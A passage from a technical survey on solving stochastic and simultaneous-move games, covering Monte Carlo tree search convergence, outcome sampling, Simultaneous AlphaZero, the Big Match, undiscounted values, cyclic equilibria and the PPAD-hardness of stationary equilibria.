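In their counterexample, only the row player acts at first, choosing either to stop and get 0 or to continue to a game of matching pennies, where a match gives 1 and a mismatch gives 0. Matching pennies has value ½, so the row player should always continue. Suppose the results of the pennies game alternate between 1 and 0, and the row player's choices repeat the pattern continue, stop, stop, continue. The rewards then repeat the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0 and average ¼.

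The row player nevertheless observes no regret. While the row player stops, nobody plays the pennies game, so its next result remains 0 until the row player continues again. Continuing would therefore have paid 0 in the second and third iterations, and it does pay 0 in the fourth. Over the cycle, continuing appears to be worth (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = ¼, which is what the row player is getting. In the pennies game, each player uses both actions equally often and has no regret either. Kovařík and Lisý add random checks that detect an opponent who departs from the pattern, after which the player switches to a safe rule. The checks make the rules properly Hannan consistent, and the players still end up far from equilibrium.

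The remedy is to change what the search passes up the tree. If each node reports the average of all its results so far, and not only the latest one, the pennies game reports numbers that approach ½. The row player then sees that continuing is better. Kovařík and Lisý prove that this version converges under the following conditions:

- The game is a finite two-player zero-sum tree in which only the opponent's current choice is hidden.
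- The rule at each node is ε-Hannan consistent.
- Every pair of actions at every node gets tried infinitely often.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the game lasts at most D rounds, the players' action frequencies then come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in every subgame, up to an error of 2D(D + 1)ε. The proof uses a form of backward induction, starting from the last round, where the players face true matrix games. Once their averages there have settled, the round before looks like a matrix game with slightly wrong entries, and the error grows a little with each earlier round.

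In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) had proved a similar theorem for an algorithm that passed averages of averages up the search tree. The newer version averages only once and converges faster in practice.

The theorem does not bound the number of simulations needed to reach good strategies, and its error bound is loose. For five rounds the bound is 60ε, but in most of Kovařík and Lisý's experiments on games of about that depth, the search often found the exact equilibrium. Plain search without the averages came just as close to equilibrium and was sometimes ten times faster. Kovařík and Lisý prove that plain search converges if the results the player uses after a longer delay are not systematically better or worse than the others. Their measurements suggest that regret matching and Exp3 have this property, but they could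 not prove it.

### A sampling method from the CFR family

CFR avoids the failure in the counterexample because it updates every node in every iteration, so no result is delayed until a later iteration. This is slow in a large tree. Outcome sampling, a variant of CFR, follows a single path per iteration and divides each result by the probability of sampling it. This gives more weight to results from rarely sampled paths, so the estimates are right on average.

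Bošanský and colleagues adapted this method to joint moves as Online Outcome Sampling. In these games, the best play from a position depends only on what can follow it, so the program can drop CFR's weighting by the opponent's earlier moves and treat each position as if the game started there. This simplifies the update and makes the estimates less noisy. Unlike the tree searches, Online Outcome Sampling has a guaranteed limit on the number of iterations needed to come within ε of equilibrium with a given probability. The limit grows with 1/δ², where δ is the probability of the least likely path, so it is very large for deep trees.

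In Goofspiel with five cards and a known prize order, Online Outcome Sampling converged faster than tree search with regret matching, Exp3 or UCT. It was the only one of the four whose error approached zero when points counted. UCT's error was still above 0.35 after 500 seconds when only winning, tying or losing counted. Online Outcome Sampling also did best in the other test games, though only narrowly in random games. In Oshi-Zumo with ten coins, its error after 500 seconds was 0.29, compared with just over 1 for regret matching, 1.50 for UCT and 1.88 for Exp3.

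A method designed for hidden-move trees beat the methods designed for joint moves once Bošanský and colleagues had adapted it to the game's rounds. This is further evidence against a sharp divide between the two kinds of solver. But none of the sampling methods is a good way to solve a small game, since backward induction solved the same five-card game exactly within seconds.

Sampling is more useful when the game is too large to solve and the program has little time per move. In 13-card Goofspiel with one second per move, all four sampling methods beat DOαβ, which could search only a few rounds ahead and relied on a hand-written estimate of each position. Regret matching was the most reliable. It won 74% of its games against DOαβ and did not lose significantly to any other sampling method. Online Outcome Sampling was close behind. Kovařík and Lisý attribute its weaker results in large games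 to the division by small probabilities, which lets a few rare paths have a large effect on the totals.

Good estimates of positions can matter more than the choice of rule. In Oshi-Zumo with 50 coins, DOαβ used an accurate hand-written estimate and won 78% to 85% of its games against the sampling methods, which finished their simulations with random moves. When the sampling methods used the same estimate, UCT won 88% of its games against DOαβ. Small versions of Oshi-Zumo rarely require mixing, which may explain why UCT's main weakness did little harm.

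### Simultaneous AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program for turn-based board games, learns by playing against itself. A neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, tree search improves these evaluations and suggestions, and the network then learns from the improved results. Becker and Sunberg extend this cycle to two-player zero-sum Markov games with simultaneous moves. In their setting, states can be continuous, each player has a finite set of actions, and transitions are deterministic.

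At each state, their program searches a tree to depth D. It runs regret matching at every node and passes averages up the tree as in Kovařík and Lisý's theorem. Where the search stops, it uses the learned value of the state instead of playing random moves. After the search, it records the average payoff, average strategies and average regrets at the starting state. The network learns to predict all of these from the state, and the next round of self-play uses its predictions.

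Searching D rounds ahead before using the learned values reduces the effect of their errors. An exact search to depth D applies the Shapley operator D times, so it multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γᴰ instead of γ. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and an added error of 0.01 per round of learning, searching five rounds deep lowers the limit on the final error from 1 to about 0.2. The added error now comes from both the search and the network's fit, and keeping the search error this small takes more computation as the tree gets deeper.

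A network may fit well on average and still be badly wrong in a few states, so Becker and Sunberg also prove a bound on the average error. It requires several assumptions:

- The training states are independent draws from a fixed distribution.
- The search at each state runs long enough to come close to the true value of the limited-depth game, which the theory says will happen eventually but not when.
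- The network fits its training data closely and is not too complex.
- The factor by which each round shrinks the old error, now γᴰC, is below 1.

The number C measures how heavily D joint moves can concentrate the training states in one region, summed over all sequences of moves. This sum makes the last condition very strict. If each player has three actions, there are 9ᴰ sequences, and C is at least 3ᴰ for the root-mean-square error. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below ⅓, which excludes most games where planning matters. The bound on the largest error does not need C, but training a network on samples doesn't guarantee a limit on its largest error. The program also trains on states from its own games rather than independent draws, so Becker and Sunberg claim the guarantee only for a simplified version.

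### Starting from learned regrets

Regret matching normally starts with all regret totals at 0, so its first strategies are poor. Simultaneous AlphaZero instead starts with the totals that its network predicts, scaled by a weight w. If the predictions stand for n₁ earlier iterations, they act like wn₁ iterations that the program does not have to run. The average strategy includes the network's predicted strategy with the same weight.

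The predictions may be wrong, and they may come from a slightly different game, because the learned values at the frontier change during training. Suppose the payoffs of the two games differ by at most d and the predicted average regrets are off by at most e. After n₂ new iterations with k actions, and provided that the starting totals are not too large, the weighted average regret is at most

Δ√(k/(wn₁ + n₂)) + wn₁(2d + e)/(wn₁ + n₂).

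A larger weight lowers the first term and raises the second. For example, with Δ = 1, k = 3, w = 1 and 64 iterations both before and after the transfer, a fresh start gives a bound of 0.217. The head start lowers the first term to 0.153 and adds half of 2d + e, so it improves the bound only if 2d + e is below about 0.127. Both terms vanish as n₂ grows, so bad predictions delay convergence but don't prevent it.

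Becker and Sunberg tested this on Dubins Tag, a pursuit game in which an attacker tries to reach a goal and a defender tries to intercept it. Both move like cars that cannot turn on the spot, and at each step they steer left, right or straight ahead. In a five-move version, one solver started from scratch and ran 64 updates at each node. The other used exact transfer, starting from the regrets and strategies of 64 earlier updates before running 64 more. The Nash gap, which adds up what each player could gain by deviating, averaged 0.251 from scratch and 0.150 with exact transfer. Any solver would get some of this 40% reduction from 64 more updates, but the practical advantage of transfer is that the program can run the earlier updates before the game.

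The benefit depended on accurate predictions. With correct payoffs in the source game, transfer still helped when the regrets and strategies had errors of 0.1, but errors of 0.2 made it worse than starting from scratch.

### Do the learned functions win games?

Becker and Sunberg then played three versions of the search against each other, each with 50 simulations per move: one without learned functions, one with learned values only, and one with learned values and regrets. Each pairing played 1,000 games in each order. The table gives player 1's average payoff in Dubins Tag, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

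| Player 1 | Player 2: nothing learned | Player 2: values only | Player 2: values and regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nothing learned** | 0.03 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| **values only** | 0.62 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| **values and regrets** | 0.59 | −0.28 | −0.40 |

Averaged over both seats, each version with learned values beats the unguided search by about 0.60. In direct play, the version that adds the regrets beats the values-only version by only about 0.05. This advantage comes entirely from player 2's seat, since the two versions score almost the same as player 1.

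In the other game, an observer satellite tries to keep a target satellite in view, and the target can hide behind the Earth or in its shadow. The observer is Player 1, and its payoff is the quality of its sensor signal. The standard errors are between 0.35 and 0.59.

| Observer | Target: nothing learned | Target: values only | Target: values and regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **nothing learned** | 14.63 | 8.47 | 8.41 |
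| **values only** | 11.42 | 7.29 | 7.37 |
| **values and regrets** | 13.97 | 8.82 | 9.36 |

Averaged over both seats, learned values beat the unguided search by 1.48. Values and regrets together beat it by 2.78, and beat values alone by 0.73, with a standard error of 0.30. Learned values make the target much better at hiding, but an observer that uses only learned values does worse than an unguided one against every target. Adding learned regrets recovers most or all of this loss.

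The learned regrets helped only when given a small weight. Becker and Sunberg used w = 0.025, and larger weights made the program rely too much on rough predictions. They trained only one model of each kind, so the standard errors do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

The experiments are good evidence for using learned values in a joint-move search. They do not show that joint moves work better than hidden ones, because none of the opponents used the hidden-move encoding. The match results also do not show how much a player who had studied the program's strategy could gain against it.

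### Learning without matrices

Policy-gradient methods do not use the matrices. They train a network that maps a player's observations to action probabilities, and adjust it to make actions that led to good results more likely. They need only each player's observations and rewards, so they work with both hidden cards and hidden moves.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Max Rudolph and colleagues (2026) found that methods based on CFR, fictitious play and double oracles did not outperform generic policy gradients. They ran thousands of training runs on games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, such as tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Many researchers had expected policy gradients to fail in games that require mixing, because two learners can keep cycling through strategies as each responds to the other.

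Policy gradients can also be combined with search. Samuel Sokota and colleagues (2025) used self-play and search during the game to reach superhuman strength at Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of the opponent's pieces. Becker and Sunberg object that this search improves the learned strategy by only a single step, so more computing time cannot keep improving it, whereas regret matching at the nodes can continue as long as time allows. Their experiments did not include a policy-gradient opponent, so they do not show whether this is an advantage in practice.

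## Where one matrix per state is not enough: undiscounted and general-sum games

A separate matrix for each state may not determine good play, even when no player has private information about the state. Shapley's theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 and payoffs that sum to zero. A zero-sum game without discounting still has a value, but good play may have to depend on the past. If the payoffs don't sum to zero, a state may have no single value to enter in the matrices.

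### The Big Match

The standard example of an undiscounted game is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, the row player stops or continues, and the column player chooses left or right.

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| **continue** | 0 now, then play again | 1 now, then play again |

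The row player would like to stop in a round when the column player chooses left. First suppose there is discounting, and weight each payment by 1 − γ so that earning 1 in every round is worth 1 in total. If v is the value of the game, its matrix is:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 1 | 0 |
| **continue** | γv | (1 − γ) + γv |

The 2×2 formula gives v = ((1 − γ) + γv)/(2 − γ), so v = ½ for every discount factor. The column player chooses each action with probability ½, and the row player stops with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/3 for γ = 0.5, 1/101 for γ = 0.99 and 1/1001 for γ = 0.999.

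As γ approaches 1, the row player's optimal probability of stopping approaches 0. But a row player who never stops earns nothing against an opponent who always chooses left.

In an undiscounted game, the payoff is the long-run average per round. Raghavan uses the lower limit of this average in case it does not converge. Setting γ = 1 in the matrix does not solve this game, because the current payment drops out. Both entries in the bottom row become v, so the matrix has value v for any v between 0 and 1, and Shapley's equation reduces to v = v.

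The row player can guarantee only 0 with a stationary strategy. If they stop with a fixed positive probability, the column player can choose right every time, and play eventually stops with a payoff of 0. The column player can still limit the row player to ½ by flipping a coin.

Letting the stopping probability depend on the round number does not help either. The column player can choose right until the row player is very unlikely to stop in any later round, then switch to left for good. The row player then gets 0 for stopping before the switch or continuing after it.

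### Stopping in response to the opponent

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that the row player can get as close to ½ as desired by keeping count of the column player's choices. The row player picks a whole number N and computes, before each round,

m = N + (number of rights so far) − (number of lefts so far).

The row player then stops with probability 1/(m + 1)². With N = 9, this probability is 1/100 in the first round. It rises to 1/25 if the column player starts with five lefts, and to 1 after nine lefts. If the column player starts with five rights instead, it falls to 1/225.

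This rule guarantees an average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. To see why, count a stop on left as 1, a stop on right as 0, and play that has not stopped after a given number of rounds as ½. The expected score is then at least m/(2(m + 1)), by induction on the number of rounds:

- With no rounds left, the score is ½, which is more than m/(2(m + 1)).
- If the column player chooses left and play continues, m falls by 1. The expected score is at least 1/(m + 1)² + [1 − 1/(m + 1)²] × (m − 1)/(2m), which simplifies to m/(2(m + 1)).
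- If the column player chooses right and play continues, m rises by 1. The expected score is at least [1 − 1/(m + 1)²] × (m + 1)/(2(m + 2)), which also simplifies to m/(2(m + 1)).

When m is 0, the row player stops at once, and the bound of 0 holds trivially.

If play never ends, the row player's long-run average is at least ½. In that case m never reaches 0, so the lefts never outnumber the rights by N, and the row player earns 1 in almost half of the rounds or more.

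Serialising the Big Match would remove the need for memory but change the value. A column player who sees the row player's choice answers stop with right and continue with left, which makes the value 0. If the row player sees the column player's choice instead, the value is 1.

### Every undiscounted game has a value

For years nobody knew whether every undiscounted zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a value. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values converge as γ approaches 1, but their result did not show that a player could guarantee the limit in the undiscounted game.

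Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that for any ε > 0, however small, the row player has a strategy that earns an average of at least the limit value minus ε, whatever the opponent does. The same strategy works in the infinite game and in every finite game that is long enough, so the row player need not know when play will end. The column player has a matching strategy.

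Their strategy generalises the idea behind Blackwell and Ferguson's rule. The row player divides the game into blocks of rounds and keeps a running score s:

1. At the start of a block, the row player chooses a discount factor by setting 1 − γ equal to s to the power −β, where β is a constant above 1.
2. During the block, they play the optimal stationary strategy for that discount factor.
3. After the block, they raise the score if the payments exceeded the value of the current state, and lower it if the payments fell short. The score never drops below a fixed floor.

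The row player therefore becomes more patient when play has gone well and less patient when it has gone badly. In the Big Match, a string of zeros lowers the discount factor, which makes stopping more likely. For m ≥ 1, Blackwell and Ferguson's rule is the same as the discounted strategy with 1 − γ = 1/(m(m + 2)).

Shapley's matrices still supply the strategy for each block, but the history of play determines which discount factor to use. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that this result holds only if the players can observe the payments. With discounting, they could play optimally without observing any past payments or actions.

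In some undiscounted games, the players need no memory. In Renault's example from the section on Shapley's reduction, the row player can guarantee 1 − ε by choosing bottom with a small fixed probability ε in every round. Raghavan gives another example, in which the column player alone controls the state, with left leading to state 1 and right to state 2.

| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right |
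|---|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| **bottom** | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With discounting, the row player's optimal probability of choosing top is (7 + γ)/8 in state 1 and (5 − γ)/8 in state 2. As γ tends to 1, these probabilities tend to 1 and ½. If the row player uses this limiting strategy, their average payoff is 3 per round whether the column player stays in state 1, stays in state 2, or alternates between them, which gives average payoffs of 4 and 2 in turn. The limiting strategy thus guarantees 3, which is the value of the undiscounted game.

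### One large matrix instead of many small ones

Mertens and Neyman proved that the value exists but gave no direct formula for it. Attia and Oliu-Barton found one almost forty years later, using a different kind of matrix game.

Suppose each player follows a deterministic stationary plan, which fixes one action for each state. Play is then a Markov chain, and the row player's expected payoff from a given starting state is a fraction n/d, where d is positive. For any number z, Attia and Oliu-Barton build a matrix W(z) with one row for each of the row player's plans and one column for each of the column player's. The entry for each pair of plans is n − zd. They prove that the discounted value of the game is the only z for which W(z) has value 0.

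The hide-and-seek game, with γ = ½, shows how this works. If the searcher always looks left and the hider always hides on the right, the total T satisfies T = 0 + ½T, or ½T = 0, so n = 0 and d = ½. If both always choose left, the game ends at once with a payment of 1, so n = d = 1. Apart from a common positive factor, W(z) is:

| | always hide left | always hide right |
|---|---|---|
| **always search left** | 1 − z | −z/2 |
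| **always search right** | −z/2 | 2 − z |

Its value is 0 when (1 − z)(2 − z) = z²/4 and the matrix has no saddle point. This rearranges to z² − 4z + 8/3 = 0, the same equation that Shapley's method gave, so z is again about 0.845.

The denominators matter because a randomising searcher draws a new action after every miss. Pairs of choices that end the game quickly therefore influence the result more than they would in a simple average of the payoffs of fixed plans. A matrix containing only the payoffs n/d would be the same as the reward matrix, whose value of ⅔ is wrong.

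For the Big Match, the same construction gives a matrix with rows (1 − z, −z) and (−(1 − γ)z, (1 − γ)(1 − z)). Its value is

(1 − γ)(1 − 2z)/(2 − γ).

This is positive for z < ½ and negative for z > ½, however close γ is to 1. The undiscounted value is therefore ½. In general, Attia and Oliu-Barton divide the value of W(z) by a power of 1 − γ, let γ approach 1, and find the z at which the result changes sign. This method also gives a new proof that the discounted values converge.

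W(z) has only one unknown, z, whereas each of Shapley's matrices contains the unknown values of other states, but W(z) can be much larger. For a game with 20 states and two actions per player in each, Shapley's method uses twenty 2×2 matrices, while W(z) has 2²⁰ (over a million) rows and as many columns. A solver can find z by bisection, checking the sign of the value of W(z) at each step, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states.

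The formula for the undiscounted value also requires finitely many actions. Attia and Oliu-Barton cite an example by Guillaume Vigeral with infinitely many actions, in which the discounted values do not converge even though payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous.

### Equilibria without a zero-sum condition

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to zero. Each state then has a table with a payoff for each player in every cell, called a bimatrix game when there are two players. A. M. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that every discounted general-sum game with finitely many players, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. No player can gain by deviating from this equilibrium, even to a strategy that uses the whole history of play.

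Farina gives a proof that resembles Nash's for a single game:

1. Start with any stationary strategies. They determine what each player earns from each state.
2. For every player, state and action, compute how much the player would gain by taking that action once and then returning to their strategy. Count losses as 0.
3. Add these gains to the action probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1.

These steps define a continuous map from the set of stationary strategy profiles to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. In every state, each player uses with positive probability some action that is no better than the player's average, so that action's gain is 0. If another action had a positive gain, rescaling would lower the first action's probability, so at a fixed point all gains are 0. Since the other players' strategies are stationary, each player faces a Markov decision process,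 where a strategy is optimal if no one-round change can improve it.

Shapley's contraction argument proves existence and uniqueness and provides a method of calculation, while Brouwer's theorem proves only existence. A general-sum game may have several stationary equilibria, and iterating the map may not converge to any of them.

### Which equilibrium gives a state its value?

Suppose a game ends with this choice, where each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

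| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose A, which gives each of them 3, or for both to choose B, which gives each of them 1. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability ¼ and has an expected payoff of ¾. The state could therefore be worth 3, 1 or ¾ to each player, depending on the equilibrium.

Suppose the game also has an earlier round, with no discounting, and the players reach this state only if both choose "go on" in that round. Let w be the state's value to each player.

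| | go on | stay |
|---|---|---|
| **go on** | w, w | 0, 2 |
| **stay** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If w is 1 or ¾, both players stay. If w is 3, it is an equilibrium for both to go on and also for both to stay. The first-round matrix therefore depends on which equilibrium the players expect in the second round, and may itself have several equilibria.

Backward induction requires an equilibrium-selection rule, which picks one equilibrium from every bimatrix game, for example the one with the highest total payoff. In a game with a last round, applying any such rule from the last round to the first gives an equilibrium of the whole game, but different rules can give different equilibria.

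The players also need to use the same rule, because if one expects A and the other expects B, both get 0. Garrido-Merchán emphasises that this problem remains even when all players receive the same payoff. A central planner can pick any of several best joint actions, but players who choose separately may pick actions from different ones. He also notes that noisy independent learning tends to select the less risky equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoffs. With w = 3 in the first round above, going on is better only if the other player does so with probability above ⅔, so such learners would tend to stay.

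A single selection rule can also exclude useful equilibria. Suppose the players reach the final choice between A and B whatever they do in the first round, which now has these payoffs:

| | cooperate | defect |
|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the final state has a fixed value, it adds the same amount to every cell, and both players defect. But they could agree to choose A later if both cooperate and B otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2 + 3 = 5, while defecting against a cooperator earns 3 + 1 = 4. The threat to choose B is credible because both later choices are equilibria. Under this agreement, the final state's value depends on how the players reached it, so a single number per state cannot represent it. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria of the final state have the same value, so the players cannot make such a threat.

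### When the matrices do not determine the mix

In games without a last round, value iteration can fail even with a selection rule. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) shows this with a turn-based game of two states and γ = ¾, in which player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2.

| State | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
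|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No pair of deterministic stationary strategies is an equilibrium. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send back, since player 1 may then send again and give player 2 another 3. But if player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, and if player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send.

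The only stationary equilibrium is mixed, although both players always know everything that has happened. Player 1 can earn 1 + ¾ + (¾)² + … = 4 by always keeping, so they are indifferent between keeping and sending only if state 2 is worth 4/(¾) = 16/3 to them. If player 2 sends with probability q, state 2 is worth 3q + 7(1 − q) to player 1, which equals 16/3 when q = 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 must send with probability ⅔.

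Each player's mix therefore depends on the other player's rewards in both states. In state 1, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to Player 1, so Player 1's own values don't determine how often to choose each.

Zinkevich and his co-authors prove that this information is missing from the whole table of state-action values, the Q values that minimax-Q learns. A small change to their game gives an example. Add ¼ to each player's reward for sending, and ¼ to each player's reward when the other keeps. In the new game, both players send with probability ½ in equilibrium, but the Q values are the same as before:

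| State | Action | Player 1's Q value | Player 2's Q value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | send | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | keep | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | send | 3 | 4 |

No rule that uses only this table can find the right strategy for both games. In a zero-sum game, however, the correct matrix at a state is enough to compute an optimal mix there. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that a method might avoid the problem by also keeping separate state values. These values differ between the two games, since state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1 in the first and 5 in the second.

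### Equilibria that cycle

When value iteration runs on the original game from a starting guess of 0, each mover picks the action with the higher current Q value. The values never settle, but after a few iterations the chosen actions repeat every five steps. Reversing their order, since later iterations describe games with more rounds to go, gives the following plan for play:

| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
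|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, if in state 1** | keep | keep | keep | send | send |
| **Player 2, if in state 2** | keep | keep | send | send | keep |

After round 5, the cycle starts again. This is a cyclic equilibrium, in which players follow a fixed sequence of stationary strategies and nobody can gain by deviating at any point. The players need a shared clock, but they do not have to randomise or remember each other's moves. Each player, on their turn, always expects more than the 4 they get in the stationary equilibrium.

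Value iteration does not converge in this game because the first step of Shapley's proof does not hold for general-sum games. A tiny change in player 1's estimates can switch their choice from keep to send, which abruptly changes the payoff player 2 expects, so the update is not a contraction.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium in every two-state, two-action, turn-based game with deterministic transitions and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. In their tests on random turn-based games with up to five states, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 steps 99.99% of the time.

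For games with simultaneous moves, they used correlated equilibria, in which a referee draws a joint action and tells each player only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying. A rule that chose the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff led to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the rules they tried led to a stationary equilibrium.

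An undiscounted general-sum game may not have even an approximate stationary equilibrium. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) gives a three-player game in which every equilibrium is cyclic.

### Taking turns does not make stationary equilibria easy

Finding an equilibrium of a single general-sum bimatrix game is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for reasons similar to Brouwer's theorem, but no known polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class. General-sum Markov games with simultaneous moves are at least as hard, since a single state can contain any bimatrix game.

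Serialising the moves might seem to avoid this difficulty, since only one player then chooses in each state. But two papers from April 2022 proved that finding stationary equilibria remains PPAD-hard:

- Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it for turn-based games with many players. They also found reward structures that allow a polynomial-time algorithm.
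- Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved it for two players, a constant discount factor and a constant allowed error.

Hardness proofs of this kind turn a circuit into a game. The probability that a player chooses a certain action in a state represents the value on a wire, and the rewards force these probabilities to satisfy the constraints set by the circuit's gates. The two-state game above shows the basic mechanism, since one player's incentives in one state determine how the other player must mix in the other state.

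Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, gave a simpler proof for two players and showed that the problem is hard for any error below about 0.0006, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. They also proved that the two-player problem is in PPAD, so it is PPAD-complete. A two-player turn-based game with rational data therefore always has a rational stationary equilibrium, like the one above with probabilities ⅔ and 5/12. Some three-player games have only irrational stationary equilibria. With four players, finding a stationary equilibrium exactly is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem.

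Relaxing Nash equilibrium to coarse correlated equilibrium does not make the problem easier if strategies must still be stationary. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a referee again recommends joint actions, but players decide whether to follow the referee before hearing any recommendation. Linear programming finds one quickly in a single bimatrix game. But in a turn-based game only one player acts at a time, so the referee has nothing to coordinate, and the mover's probabilities in such an equilibrium already form a Nash equilibrium. The hardness result of Daskalakis and his co-authors therefore also covers stationary coarse correlated equilibria.

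This left open whether the problem is hard only because control passes back and forth between the players. In July 2026, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if one player controls all transitions and each player has only two actions. In the zero-sum case, by contrast, a single linear program is enough.

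These results are conditional in two ways. First, PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if some problems in PPAD have none. This would be false if P equalled NP, a question that Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes as still open in December 2026. Second, if players need only have no incentive to deviate on average over the starting states, rather than from every state, hardness at a constant error also depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Under this conjecture, satisfying almost all the gates of a certain kind of circuit is as hard as satisfying all of them. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves several versions of the conjecture equivalent, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (October 2026) still treats it as unproved.

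The hardness also depends on requiring stationary strategies. If strategies may use the round number, a solver can cut the game off after enough rounds and apply backward induction. With γ = ½ and payoffs between 0 and 1, all rounds after the tenth are together worth less than 0.001. In a turn-based game, the player to move picks the best action at each step, which gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. With simultaneous moves, the solver can quickly find a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state and round, but finding a Nash equilibrium for each would still be hard.

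Farina and colleagues describe another approach for games with a single controller. If the referee may draw a complete stationary plan for each player before play begins, no-regret learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently. The initial draw correlates the players' actions across states and rounds, which a separate recommendation in each state cannot do.
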